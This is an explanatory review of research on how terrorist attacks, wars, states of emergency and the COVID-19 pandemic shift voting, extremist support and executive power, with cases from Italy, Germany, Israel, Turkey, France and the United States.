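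It is unclear from the election studies which voters shift after attacks. In Israel, left-leaning localities moved to the right after local attacks, as one would expect if threat affects nearly everyone. Rocket sirens, however, had larger effects on voting where Likud was already strong, which fits the idea that threat activates existing leanings.

After the attacks in Germany, the AfD gained more among people without a university education. Sabet and colleagues link this to the idea of an "authoritarian reflex" among people who feel left behind by globalization. But the AfD also gained among former supporters of the center-right CDU and the socialist Left party, and residents did not become more worried about terrorism. Under this theory, people seek protection from whoever threatens them, yet these voters moved toward the party whose views on immigration were closest to the attackers'.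 A simpler explanation is that the attacks made immigration a more prominent local issue.

The emotion an attack produces may also matter. Godefroidt cites research linking anger to support for military retaliation and the far right, and fear to support for precautions such as deporting immigrants. In the British surveys, anger was the strongest reaction in the first month. Fear might even hurt extremists if it leads voters to choose mainstream candidates because they seem safer.

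Economic conditions may also influence the reaction. The sociologist Joscha Legewie studied nine European countries after the 2002 bombing in Bali, Indonesia. Attitudes toward immigrants worsened significantly only in Finland, Poland and Portugal, and unemployment had recently risen a lot in the last two. This suggests that an attack does more political damage when people are already competing for jobs, but two countries are very little evidence.

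### Far-right attacks and non-Western countries

Only 35 of the 1,733 estimates that Godefroidt collected, or 2%, concern far-right terrorism, so there is little evidence to compare with the German study. That study does not show that far-right attacks generally help far-right parties, since most of the German attacks were minor and got little national attention. A massacre that dominates the news for weeks could instead discredit the attacker's cause.

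Studies of public attitudes outside the West are just as scarce. Godefroidt found seven: two in Nigeria and one each in Colombia, Egypt, Morocco, Pakistan and South Africa. Across all countries, only 15 studies examined members of minority groups, who may have the most to fear from a backlash.

The political scientist Arzu Kibris found that in Turkey's 1991 and 1995 elections, right-wing parties did better where the Kurdish militant group PKK had killed more soldiers and police officers. This resembles the pattern in Israel, where voters turned to parties that promised a harder line.

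The broadest study, by Martin Gassebner and colleagues, covers more than 800 elections in 115 countries. It found that terrorist attacks make cabinets more likely to be replaced after an election, whereas a lasting rally effect would make them less likely to be replaced. This could be partly because unstable countries have both more terrorism and shorter-lived governments. A change of cabinet can bring in hawks, doves or extremists, so the finding doesn't show which of them gains.

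## Wars and the politics that followed them

Wars last longer than terrorist attacks and kill far more people, and governments can lose them. The First World War helped extremists in Italy and Germany. In Italy, the socialists gained first, and their success frightened landowners and middle-class voters into backing Mussolini.

### Italy from 1919 to 1924

Italy entered the war in May 1915, although most members of parliament were against it. The Socialist Party opposed the war and had expelled Benito Mussolini, who had edited its newspaper, for campaigning for Italy to enter. Italy finished on the winning side but gained less territory than nationalists had expected, and they called the result a "mutilated victory". More than half a million Italian soldiers had died, and a severe recession followed the war.

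In Italy's 1919 election the Socialists doubled their share of the vote to 32.3% and became the largest party, while Mussolini's new fascist movement won no seats. The Socialists had by then joined the Communist International and called for the violent conquest of power. In September 1920 workers occupied factories across the country, and in local elections that autumn the number of municipalities under Socialist control rose from 300 to 2,100. Landowners and businessmen began to fund fascist squads, which beat and killed socialists and drove elected councils from office. In February 1921 the government's chief official in Pavia reported that the local landowners' association was giving the fascists large sums in return for protection against strikes.

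In *War, Socialism, and the Rise of Fascism*, Acemoglu, De Feo and colleagues (2022) used data on 5,775 municipalities to test whether fear of socialism caused the fascist surge. They relied on war deaths, which had raised the Socialist vote in some towns more or less by chance. Simply comparing towns with more and fewer Socialist voters would have been misleading, because a left-wing town is likely to vote Socialist in one election and resist the fascists in the next.

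The researchers used a roll of honor with 529,028 names to count the foot soldiers each municipality had lost. They left out volunteers and elite assault troops, because towns keen on the war would have supplied more of them. They compared municipalities in the same province whose men had died in the same regiments, so that the remaining differences in death rates mostly reflected luck on the battlefield. The death rate was unrelated to sixteen earlier characteristics of the towns, including literacy, crime, strikes and the Socialist vote in 1913.

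The calculation has two steps:

Socialist vote in 1919 = γ × (foot soldiers' deaths ÷ males over six) + controls

Fascist support = α × (Socialist vote predicted by the first step) + controls

According to the first step, the Socialist vote would have been about 5.5 to 6.5 percentage points lower if no foot soldiers had died. The second step uses only the part of the Socialist vote that the deaths predict. Acemoglu and colleagues then scaled the result up to the whole rise of almost 16 points in the Socialist vote between 1913 and 1919.

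| Fascist support | Amount linked to the Socialist rise | Average municipality |
|---|---|---|
| Violent attacks per 1,000 people, 1920–22 | 0.036 | 0.04 |
| Chance of a local party branch, 1921 | 7.9 points | 14.5% |
| Share of the vote, 1921 | 1.3 points | 5.1% |
| Share of the vote, 1924 | 8 points | 61.9% |

Fear of socialism could therefore account for most of the fascist violence but only a modest part of the fascist vote. In their introduction, Acemoglu and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the fascists' gain between 1919 and 1924 to this fear. That share fits the 1921 election, but their own estimate for 1924 is about an eighth, and by then Mussolini was prime minister and fascists were intimidating voters.

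The results for votes depend entirely on the war deaths. If the analysis leaves them out, the Socialist vote in 1919 has practically no relationship with the fascist vote in 1921 or 1924. The method also assumes that deaths helped the fascists only by first helping the Socialists, but deaths might also have helped them by making bereaved families more nationalist. However, towns with more deaths did not give the Nationalist Party more votes in 1919 or build more war memorials, and deaths did not lead to more fascist activity where the Socialists were weak. These checks make fear of socialism the more likely explanation. The influenza epidemic of 1918 and a drought the following winter also raised the Socialist vote, but the evidence that they then helped the fascists is much weaker.

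Disappointed socialists were probably a minority of fascist voters in 1924, although some earlier scholars thought the fascists had mainly won them over. The fascists received 4.67 million votes that year. The Socialists had lost about 780,000 since 1919, which would be only 17% of the fascist total even if all of these voters had switched. The Catholic Popular Party and the traditional right lost 2.16 million.

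Landowners mattered most in the early years. Where they already had an association for dealing with farm workers, the Socialist surge led to much more fascist violence than elsewhere, and to more fascist votes in 1921. By 1924, the presence of entrepreneurs and people living off investments mattered more. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because landowners may have organized where conflict with laborers was already worst.

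Votes alone would not have brought Mussolini to power. The fascists won only a small share of the vote in 1921, and they owed some of it to the liberal prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, who had let them join an electoral alliance against the left. When about 25,000 fascists marched on Rome in October 1922, Luigi Facta, by then prime minister, wanted to send troops to stop them. The king refused and then asked Mussolini to form a government.

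### German deaths and German veterans

In Germany, war deaths seem to have helped the nationalist right directly. *War and Nationalism* (De Juan, Haass and colleagues, 2023) uses records of 7.5 million German soldiers who died or were wounded in the First World War to calculate the share of each county's casualties who died. A patriotic county might send more men to the front and so have more casualties, but whether a soldier survived being hit depended largely on battle conditions.

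*War and Nationalism* reports that right-wing nationalist parties, including the Nazis, did 2.6 percentage points better in German counties where the First World War death rate was above the median. This gap existed throughout the interwar period, so it can't explain why the Nazi vote rose sharply between 1928 and 1932. The deaths probably created a lasting pool of nationalist voters, whom the Nazis could win over once the Depression came. Comparing counties doesn't capture any effect the defeat had on Germany as a whole.

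Civilians, not veterans, drove this effect, and it was concentrated in places with an existing tradition of commemorating war. De Juan and colleagues think that exposure to deaths made people identify more strongly with the nation. A study of France, *The war has ruined us for everything*, similarly links the experience of war to demand for the far-right National Front's nationalism, and suggests that remembrance can make such effects last.

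Returning soldiers also changed German politics. Koenig, in *Loose Cannons*, studied elections from 1893 to 1933 and found that the return of veterans went along with a large and lasting shift from the left to the right. The evidence on the reasons is only suggestive, but it points to soldiers becoming more nationalist and more anti-communist. The shift weakened the Weimar Republic, because the Social Democrats were among its main supporters and the right had opposed its constitution. Acemoglu and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of Koenig's study, say the veterans' votes went to the nationalist DNVP and not directly to the Nazis. The Nazis called themselves the party of the front soldier, but the historian Donson points out in *The Path War Youth Generation Took to National Socialism* that they were also a party of youth.

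The two German studies are compatible, even though one attributes the rightward shift to civilians and the other to veterans. Veterans could have moved to the right everywhere, regardless of how many of their neighbors had died.

In Italy, by contrast, the Socialists did better in 1919 in areas with more of the older veterans, who had seen the worst of the fighting and may have welcomed the party's campaign for early demobilization. Nearly half of the Socialist deputies elected that year were ex-servicemen. Italians who were angry about the war could vote for a party that had opposed it from the start. The German Social Democrats, however, had voted to fund the war in 1914, and after the defeat generals and nationalists spread the lie that socialists and Jews had stabbed an unbeaten army in the back.

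### Britain in 1945

In July 1945, two months after Germany's surrender, British voters removed Winston Churchill's Conservatives from office. Labour won 393 of the 640 seats with about 48% of the vote, up from 38% at the previous election in 1935. More than 80% of the public had approved of Churchill as prime minister that May, but his popularity did not carry over to his party.

A socialist party benefited from the war in Britain in 1945, as one had in Italy in 1919, but no fascist reaction followed in Britain. Churchill tried to make voters afraid of socialism by warning in a broadcast that a Labour government would need "some form of Gestapo". This was hard to believe because Labour ministers had run much of the home front in his own coalition since 1940. Labour promised housing, full employment and social insurance, and had no plans for a revolution. The Communists won two seats. The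 government had banned the main fascist party in 1940 and interned its leader, so voters who might have wanted a fascist alternative had few options.

### When wars help hardliners

Hardliners seem to have gained most where a war ended in defeat, or in a victory that felt like defeat, and where they could blame an enemy at home. After the First World War, Germany had lost, and Italian nationalists felt cheated despite their country's victory. Both countries also had a revolutionary left that frightened property owners. Neither condition held in Britain in 1945, because the country had clearly won and its left had helped it win. De Bromhead and colleagues also found that fascists gained more after 1929 in countries defeated in the First World War, which fits this pattern.

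The evidence comes from a few countries, many of them new democracies, and mostly from one war. Fear of the left can also help hardliners in countries that have not lost a war. According to a VoxEU summary of the Italian study, military dictatorships in Latin America, Turkey and Indonesia later used the threat of socialism as an excuse for taking power.

Defeat can also remove hardliners from power. Argentina's military rulers lost the Falklands War in 1982 and had to give way to an elected government the following year. Defeat may hurt whoever gets the blame. Germany's generals had run its war effort in the First World War, but a civilian politician signed the armistice, and many Germans thought the democrats who then governed had betrayed the country.

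### Cooperation after violence

People who have lived through war violence often become more cooperative. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), the economist Michal Bauer and colleagues reviewed nearly 20 studies, with surveys and experiments from more than 40 countries. People exposed to more violence tended to participate more in their communities and to behave more generously in experiments. In Sierra Leone, for example, members of households that had suffered in the civil war were more likely to attend community meetings. In northern Uganda, young men whom rebels had abducted were later more likely to vote.

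This cooperation probably doesn't extend far beyond people's own group. In experiments in Sierra Leone and in Georgia, which fought a short war with Russia in 2008, Bauer and other colleagues asked participants to divide rewards between themselves and an anonymous partner. Those who had experienced the conflict as older children or young adults shared more equally with people from their own community, but not with outsiders. The outsiders were from elsewhere in the same country, so the experiments didn't test how participants would have treated the enemy. In Tajikistan, where a civil war had set neighbors against each other, Alessandra Cassar and colleagues found that victims trusted people in their own area less.

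Bauer and colleagues warn that more cooperation within groups does not necessarily bring peace between them. Such cooperation may also be compatible with the German findings, because a town that came together to mourn its dead could have become both kinder to its own people and more receptive to nationalists.

### Israel since October 2023

On October 7, 2023, Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israel's war in Gaza then killed tens of thousands of Palestinians. Israeli opinion became more hawkish, but the governing parties lost support.

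In early 2025, 21% of Israelis thought that Israel and a Palestinian state could coexist peacefully, down 14 percentage points from the spring of 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2025). The decline partly continues an older trend, since the share was 50% in 2013 (Pew Research Center, *Views of the potential for lasting peace*, 2025), but the share fell about as far between 2023 and 2025 as in the previous ten years.

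The Israel Democracy Institute's *Two Years since Oct. 7* (2025) found that even among left-wing Jews in Israel, the share who thought Palestinians had a right to a state fell from 73% to 57% within a year. People may have been reacting more to danger than to right-wing ideology. In a survey described in World Israel News' *Survey shows ‘complete collapse’ of Israeli left since Oct. 7*, support for annexing Palestinian territory was low and had hardly changed since before the October 7 attack.

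Israel's government was unpopular after the October 7 attack. In an Israel Democracy Institute poll, 64% of Israelis wanted Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu to take responsibility for the attack and resign, either immediately or after the war. An earlier poll, published in the newspaper Maariv soon after the attack, showed his party, Likud, falling from 32 seats to 19. In the same poll, reported in The Times of Israel's *Poll shows backing for Netanyahu imploding, Gantz taking the rudder*, the coalition's two most hardline parties, Otzma Yehudit and Religious Zionism, together fell from 14 seats to 9. The centrist party of Benny Gantz, a former army chief who had just joined the war cabinet, rose from 12 to 41. Voters seem to have been looking for safety. The coalition as a whole was down to 42 seats, from 64 at the 2022 election, but Israel National News reported that it had already slipped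 to 55 in the previous survey.

On October 27, 2026, Israel held its first parliamentary election since the attack. Netanyahu's bloc fell from 48.4% of the vote to 42.1%, and from 64 of the 120 seats to 53, according to Drukman's *How Netanyahu's bloc gained 83,000 votes but lost 11 Knesset seats* (2026). Likud and the ultra-Orthodox party Shas lost five seats each. After three years of war, the coalition's most extreme parties, Otzma Yehudit and Religious Zionism, won 13 seats between them, only one fewer than in 2022, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026* (2026).

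It is hard to tell how much of the coalition's loss was due to October 7. Weeks before the vote, 68% of Jewish Israelis called the attack a central factor in their choice, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Israelis Reveal Their Main Considerations in Deciding Which Party to Vote for* (2026). But Shas probably lost voters because it opposed drafting ultra-Orthodox men into the army. The bloc also received about 83,000 more votes than in 2022, but its share fell because turnout rose sharply, especially among Arab citizens. Some of the lost seats were due to the electoral threshold, which had kept some opposition and Arab parties out of parliament in 2022. If seats had exactly matched votes, the bloc would have fallen from about 58 seats to about 51.

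Most voters who rejected the government did not turn to dovish parties. The largest opposition party, with 21 seats, was Yashar, led by Gadi Eisenkot, another former army chief. A party led by Naftali Bennett, a right-wing former prime minister who has long opposed a Palestinian state, won 12. The left-wing Democrats won eight. Israelis could vote against Netanyahu without giving up their hawkish views. Mussolini and Hitler were in opposition when they campaigned on the grievances of the First World War, but Israel's hardliners were in office on October 7 and had to answer for the failure to prevent the attack.

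Netanyahu lost the election but stayed on as caretaker prime minister. Both Arab parties recommended Eisenkot, who received the first chance to form a government, but they did not commit to joining it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gadi Eisenkot receives Knesset mandate from President Isaac Herzog* (2026). Talks between Yashar and Likud in November ended without a deal. Israel was still waiting for a new government on December 6, the last day of Eisenkot's initial 28-day period, Stickings reported in *Eisenkot's talks with ultra-Orthodox party keep Israel waiting for new government* (2026).

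## States of emergency and executive power

A state of emergency gives more power to whoever governs, moderate or extremist. François Hollande, France's center-left president, declared one in November 2015, and Turkey's increasingly authoritarian president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, did so eight months later. A successor with very different aims can also inherit the powers, as Hitler did with those in Article 48 of the Weimar constitution when he became chancellor.

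### What emergency rules allow

About 90% of the world's constitutions contain emergency provisions. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt describe them in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of their 2024 book *State of Emergency*. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014.

In 2017, 81% of constitutions with emergency provisions allowed the head of state to declare a state of emergency, up from 59% in 1950. Just over half required someone else, most often the legislature, to approve the decision. The most common grounds are war, threats to internal security and natural disasters. Only about 8% of these constitutions mention an economic emergency, so a banking crisis would rarely be enough by itself to justify a declaration, though about a quarter accept a vague "general danger".

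About 69% of constitutions let the government suspend some rights during an emergency. Governments can often ban demonstrations and strikes, censor the press, search homes without a warrant and deploy soldiers inside the country. Armenia's 1995 constitution also ruled out votes of no confidence during emergencies. Only 15% of emergency provisions explicitly forbid dissolving the legislature, and some leaders have dissolved it to remove the main body overseeing them.

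In the Roman Republic, emergency powers lapsed after six months. Today, only about 36% of constitutions both set a time limit and require the legislature's consent for an extension. *Permanent Emergency* argues that constitutions pay far more attention to how emergencies start than to how they end. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed requiring a larger parliamentary majority for each extension, so that a smaller and smaller minority could end the emergency.

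### Which rules invite abuse

Bjørnskov and Voigt built an index of how much power a constitution gives the government in an emergency. It is the average of six scores:

index = (declaration + approval + grounds + dissolution + rights + censorship and expropriation) ÷ 6

Each score runs from 0 (tight limits) to 1 (no effective limits). The first three measure how easily a government can declare an emergency, and the last three what it gains by doing so. Hungary's 2011 constitution scores 0.71. The average is 0.31 for both democracies and autocracies, so emergency provisions are a poor indicator of how democratic a country is.

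The six scores count equally because there is no accepted theory of which matters most. The index covers only constitutions, so it misses the French emergency of 2015 and American national emergencies, which are both based on ordinary laws.

Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments declare more emergencies after natural disasters when the rules make it easier to do so, but they found no such difference after political turmoil. A leader facing an uprising probably declares an emergency however difficult the procedure is.

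Some governments break the law when they use emergency powers. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classified 115 of 853 emergencies as unlawful because the government ignored the procedure for declaring the emergency, exceeded its powers or kept the emergency in force past the legal time limit. Autocracies did this more often than democracies. Among the 97 emergencies that followed domestic events, the study found more violations where the constitution listed more grounds for an emergency. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that democracies were more likely than autocracies to commit violations during the pandemic, though permissive provisions were again associated with a higher risk.

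Emergencies were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This may be because governments skip the vote when they expect to lose it. A count of unlawful emergencies is therefore an imperfect measure of abuse, since strict rules are easier to break and loose ones make some abuses legal.

The common claim that emergency powers outlast emergencies is true of some emergencies but too strong as a general rule. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, tested it on 850 emergencies by measuring how long civil liberties and the quality of institutions took to recover. A fair share of countries recovered very quickly. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power, and some countries may never have recovered.

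Courts and opposition parties seem to limit the abuse of emergency powers. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions*, which covers established democracies between 1973 and 2018, found less abuse where the high court was independent and the opposition could investigate the government. But countries with such courts may also elect fewer leaders who want to abuse their powers, which could explain some of the difference.

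### Erosion under a state of emergency

By the best-known estimate, democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. The estimate comes from *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), which used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016.

The second edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), raises the figure to 75%. It covers the same number of democracies and the same years, so the increase probably comes from changes in how the researchers coded or analyzed the data. Both figures are relative. If a democracy normally had a 4% chance of starting to erode in a given year, that chance would rise to about 6.4% under the first estimate and 7% under the second. At those rates, most emergencies would still pass without serious erosion.

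In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney measure democratic erosion with data from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), which asks thousands of experts to rate countries. They report 54 episodes of substantial erosion or breakdown. When serious erosion coincided with a state of emergency, democracy went on to collapse in 86% of cases. They don't give the corresponding figure for erosion without an emergency, so it is unclear whether emergencies made collapse more likely.

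Lührmann and Rooney compare a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of serious illness and can also make the patient worse. A leader who already plans to dismantle democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency, but might have dismantled it some other way without one. An insurgency could also lead to an emergency and damage democracy by itself. The researchers adjusted for factors such as economic development and inequality, but couldn't adjust for a leader's intentions.

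Part of the link may also be true by definition. V-Dem's ratings cover freedom of expression and association, so a government that bans protests for six months will probably lower its country's score, even if it then lifts the ban.

### Emergencies after natural disasters

Peltz found that democracy declined after governments declared emergencies because of man-made domestic events, but found no decline after emergencies they declared because of natural disasters, whose timing leaders cannot choose. If emergency powers eroded democracy by themselves, democracy should have declined after both.

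*Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar result. States of emergency over armed conflict or mass protest were associated with weaker democratic institutions. In data on 170 countries, natural disasters themselves were followed by more freedom of expression and a more active civil society, at least briefly. This may be partly because disasters expose official incompetence and lead citizens to organize their own relief. The 1985 earthquake in Mexico brought unprecedented criticism of an authoritarian government.

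These findings suggest that much of the link Lührmann and Rooney found comes from the political conflict behind an emergency. But they don't prove that emergency powers are harmless, because a government dealing with a flood has less reason to use them against opponents.

Repeated disasters may be more dangerous. *Climate Change, Political Conflict, and Democratic Resilience* (Beacham, Hafner-Burton and Schneider, 2024) studied almost 100 democracies between 1970 and 2021 and found that democracy was more likely to decline in countries with frequent disasters, especially if the government had little capacity to help. Beacham and colleagues attribute this to long states of emergency and the repression of protests. *Storm autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu) found that storms lowered island countries' scores on a standard democracy index by about 4% the following year.

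Peltz's result may differ because it concerns only established democracies, which can usually afford to rebuild. Disasters also destroy homes and livelihoods, so researchers can't isolate the effect of emergency law even by using the random timing of storms.

Emergency powers might cause some crises. Bryan Rooney's thesis *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* found that strong emergency powers give democratic leaders an incentive to stir up international conflict. Rooney predicted the strength of each country's emergency powers from how specific its constitution is. This method works only if a constitution's specificity doesn't affect conflict in some other way, which is hard to verify.

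### Turkey after the coup attempt

On the night of July 15, 2016, part of Turkey's army tried to overthrow Erdoğan. More than 240 people died, not counting the plotters. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States who had once been Erdoğan's ally.

Turkey's purge began before its state of emergency. The day after the coup attempt, the board that oversees the country's judges suspended more than 2,700 of them. Five days later, parliament approved a three-month state of emergency, which it extended seven times.

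The cabinet, chaired by Erdoğan, could now issue decrees with the force of law. The first decree closed more than 1,000 private schools and let the police hold suspects for up to 30 days without charge. Later decrees dismissed long lists of named public employees without individual hearings. In October 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that it had no power to review the decrees. By Good Authority's count, the government fired more than 140,000 people, jailed more than 40,000 and shut down 1,500 civil groups.

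A September 2016 decree made it easier to replace elected mayors with government appointees, and the government used it mostly against a pro-Kurdish party. That November, police arrested the leaders of the HDP, the main pro-Kurdish party in parliament.

In January 2017 Turkey's parliament passed amendments that would abolish the post of prime minister and concentrate executive power in the presidency. Turks voted on the amendments on April 16, still under the state of emergency. Authorities restricted some of the "no" campaign's events, and a decree had removed the penalties for one-sided election coverage by private broadcasters. Voters approved the amendments with 51.4% of the vote. Emergency rule could have decided a vote this close, though nobody can show that it did.

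Erdoğan won the presidential election of June 2018, also under the emergency, and the new system then took full effect. The emergency lapsed in July, but several of its powers survived in some form:

| Power | During the emergency | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Decrees | Cabinet under the president, with the force of law | President alone, in ordinary times, but not on basic rights |
| Elected mayors | Government appointees could replace them | Same power in ordinary law |
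| Public employees | Dismissal by decree | Dismissal over alleged terrorist links, initially for three more years |
| Detention without charge | Up to 30 days, later 14 | Up to 12 days in some cases, initially for three more years |

Turkey's state of emergency accelerated a concentration of power that had begun earlier. Erdoğan had wanted a stronger presidency for years, and the government had already tightened its control over the courts and the media. But without emergency decrees, the government would have found it much harder to dismiss so many people so quickly, or to hold the referendum with so many opponents in jail.

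### France after the Paris attacks

France's state of emergency rests on a 1955 law introduced during the Algerian War. The cabinet can declare an emergency for 12 days, and only parliament can extend it. After the attacks of November 2015, parliament extended the emergency six times, until November 1, 2017.

The law let officials order house searches and house arrests without a judge's approval. Police carried out more than 4,000 searches. Officials also used the powers against people unconnected to terrorism, such as about two dozen climate activists they put under house arrest before the Paris climate summit.

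Courts and parliament set some limits in France, unlike in Turkey. In February 2016 the Constitutional Council struck down a rule that let police copy data from computers during searches. Hollande wanted to write the state of emergency into the constitution and strip convicted terrorists of French citizenship, but gave up when the two chambers of parliament couldn't agree on a text.

Emergency rule did not keep France's governing Socialists in power. The country was still under it when the presidential election began, one week after the Turkish referendum. Hollande did not run, and the Socialist candidate won just over 6% in the first round. Emmanuel Macron then defeated the far-right candidate, Marine Le Pen, in the second.

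Just before the state of emergency ended, parliament moved four emergency powers into ordinary counterterrorism law. Officials can confine a suspect to a particular municipality, close places of worship that incite terrorism and set up security zones around events. Police can still search homes to prevent terrorism, but now need a judge's approval. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them and then made them permanent in 2021.

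The emergency powers France kept are narrower than the originals, and opponents of the government can still win elections. But France already had more independent courts and a freer press than Turkey, so its emergency rules may explain little of the difference in outcome. Governments can also gain similar powers without an emergency. *State of Emergency* cites a 2017 Amnesty International report that found that new counterterrorism measures were weakening judicial control across Europe, including in countries that had not declared an emergency.

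### National emergencies in the United States

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American president can declare an emergency alone and activate powers in more than 100 laws. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents often do. One that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has lasted more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution.

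In 2019, Donald Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to get money for a wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. Congress voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution. Joe Biden ended the emergency in 2021. Lührmann and Rooney warned in Good Authority that the declaration could enable further democratic decline, though they considered American democracy much more robust than Turkey's.

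Trump declared new emergencies over the border and energy on the first day of his second term in January 2025. He later used emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits to impose tariffs, but the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law he had relied on does not authorize tariffs. In August 2025 Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington, D.C., and took control of the city's police. That power expired after 30 days because Congress did not extend it.

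V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy, a status the country had held for over 50 years. It is difficult to say how much the emergencies contributed, because Trump also expanded presidential power in ways that required no emergency, such as by firing members of independent agencies.

### Five democracies in decline

*Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty 2026), a report for the Israel Democracy Institute, compares South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. Each country had been a democracy for at least 15 years before its decline. The institute's *Summary* describes a "clear link" between states of emergency and faster democratic erosion. But Dagan and Benvenisty chose only countries where democracy had declined, so their comparison can show how leaders use emergencies but not how often emergencies lead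 to decline. The *Summary* also notes that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

Leaders can sometimes legislate by decree without a formal emergency. In Venezuela, a temporary law of 2000 gave President Hugo Chávez this power, and he issued 49 decrees under it. In India, Narendra Modi's government has often used presidential orders in a similar way.

In Hungary, democratic erosion began in 2010, and the government has ruled under successive states of emergency since 2015, including one during the COVID-19 pandemic. The emergencies therefore can't have started the erosion. However, Orbán's government rewrote the constitution's emergency provisions early on, which made the later emergencies more useful to it.

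India also shows that a country can recover from severe abuse of emergency powers. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi jailed opponents and censored the press under an emergency that began in 1975. She also had the constitution amended to limit the courts' power to review emergencies. Gandhi called an election in 1977 and lost, and the new government reversed the amendment.

In South Korea, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on December 3, 2024, and an order banned political activity. The constitution lets a majority of the National Assembly end martial law, and within hours 190 of its 300 members got into the building and voted to do so. They succeeded partly because crowds gathered, parliamentary staff blocked the soldiers, and some soldiers hesitated. A more obedient army might have kept the members out.

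## The COVID-19 pandemic

COVID-19 threatened lives, caused a sharp recession and led governments to restrict daily life, all within a few weeks in early 2020. Populist parties and leaders mostly lost support in the first two years of the pandemic. Many later made large gains, but it is unclear how much the pandemic contributed. The virus reached almost every country at once, so researchers have no group of unaffected countries for comparison.

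### Populists lose support

*The Great Reset* (Foa, Romero-Vidal and colleagues, 2022) compared surveys from before and during the pandemic, including YouGov interviews with almost 82,000 people in 27 countries. Many mainstream leaders gained approval in early 2020 as the public rallied behind them, but populist leaders' approval ratings fell by an average of 10 percentage points between the second quarter of 2020 and the end of 2021. In almost every country, fewer people agreed with populist ideas, such as the claim that a corrupt elite exploits ordinary people.

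The share of Europeans who intended to vote for a populist party also fell, by about 11 points. This is hard to reconcile with the party averages in the same report, where populist parties in government gained about two points and those in opposition lost about five. The 11-point figure is weighted by population, so a few large countries probably account for much of the fall.

Foa and colleagues mainly blame the way populists handled the pandemic. Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, called the disease "a light flu". On average, populist governments acted later and their countries had more excess deaths. In June 2020, approval of the government's pandemic response was 11 points lower in countries with populists in government than elsewhere, and by the end of the year the gap was 16 points. Foa and colleagues also suggest that a common threat made people less hostile to supporters of other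 parties, and that the recession hurt big cities more than the poorer regions where populists had done best. These explanations are plausible, but a comparison of surveys from before and after 2020 can't separate them from each other or from anything else that changed in those years.

Populists who acted early could stay popular. El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, closed the border to foreigners before the country had a confirmed case, and his party won two-thirds of the seats in the February 2021 legislative election.

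Support for undemocratic forms of government rose as voters turned away from populists. In May 2020 more than a third of people in Western Europe and the United States said it would be good to have a strong leader who ignores parliament and elections, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. More people also wanted experts to make decisions instead of the government. The share of Americans who called democracy a bad system rose from 10.5% in late 2019 to 25.8% in late 2021, according to *Support for populist politics 'collapsed' during the pandemic* (2022). Some of that rise probably reflects the bitter aftermath of the 2020 election.

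Some of these answers may have been a passing reaction to the virus. In a survey experiment, people gave less democratic answers when YouGov asked what would be good for handling a crisis like the pandemic than when it asked about running the country in general. The exceptions were countries that already had populist leaders, such as Brazil, Mexico and Turkey, where people had more doubts about letting a strongman handle the pandemic.

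### A flight to safety

Bisbee and Honig (2021), in *Flight to Safety*, argue that anxious voters turn to establishment candidates, much as anxious investors sell risky assets and buy safe ones. Their main evidence comes from the 2020 Democratic presidential primary between Joe Biden, a former vice-president, and Bernie Sanders, a self-described democratic socialist. They estimate that the outbreak moved 7 to 15 percentage points of the vote from Sanders to Biden.

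Biden was already surging when the virus arrived, because two moderate rivals had dropped out and endorsed him at the start of March. Bisbee and Honig therefore adjusted for the date of each vote and compared counties within the same television market. Some markets cross state lines, so people who saw the same news and advertisements voted on different days, some before the first local case and some after.

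Malmberg and Scates (2023) reproduced these results using the original data and code in a replication study, also titled *Flight to Safety*. They then tried a newer version of difference-in-differences that compares newly exposed places only with places that are still unexposed. The standard version can give a misleading average when an effect varies between places or over time, partly because it may compare places that get the virus later with places that already have it.

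With this method, the outbreak still seemed to hurt Sanders, but the estimate was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.45). Malmberg and Scates applied the method to whole media markets instead of counties, which left them with 40 observations, only 18 of which had confirmed cases by the later vote. A test this small could easily miss a real effect, but the result does mean that the range of 7 to 15 points depends on the original method.

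The evidence from primaries for the House of Representatives was more robust. Bisbee and Honig found that candidates endorsed by the Tea Party, a right-wing anti-establishment movement, did worse in districts with more COVID-19 cases. The result remained after Malmberg and Scates added missing candidates from two states and corrected the list of endorsements. However, they called the effects "extremely modest" and found no clear effect on candidates backed by the left-wing group Justice Democrats. There were only 16 such candidates, too few to establish whether voters also avoided left-wing outsiders.

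It is also uncertain whether the flight to safety extended to Europe. Bisbee and Honig report that COVID-19 helped mainstream candidates in the French municipal elections of March 2020. But Davidson, Hagemeister and Lall (2022) found that early superspreader events raised the vote share of the far-right National Rally in the same elections. They also studied Twitter data from five Western European countries and found that online support for right-wing populists grew more in regions with more cases.

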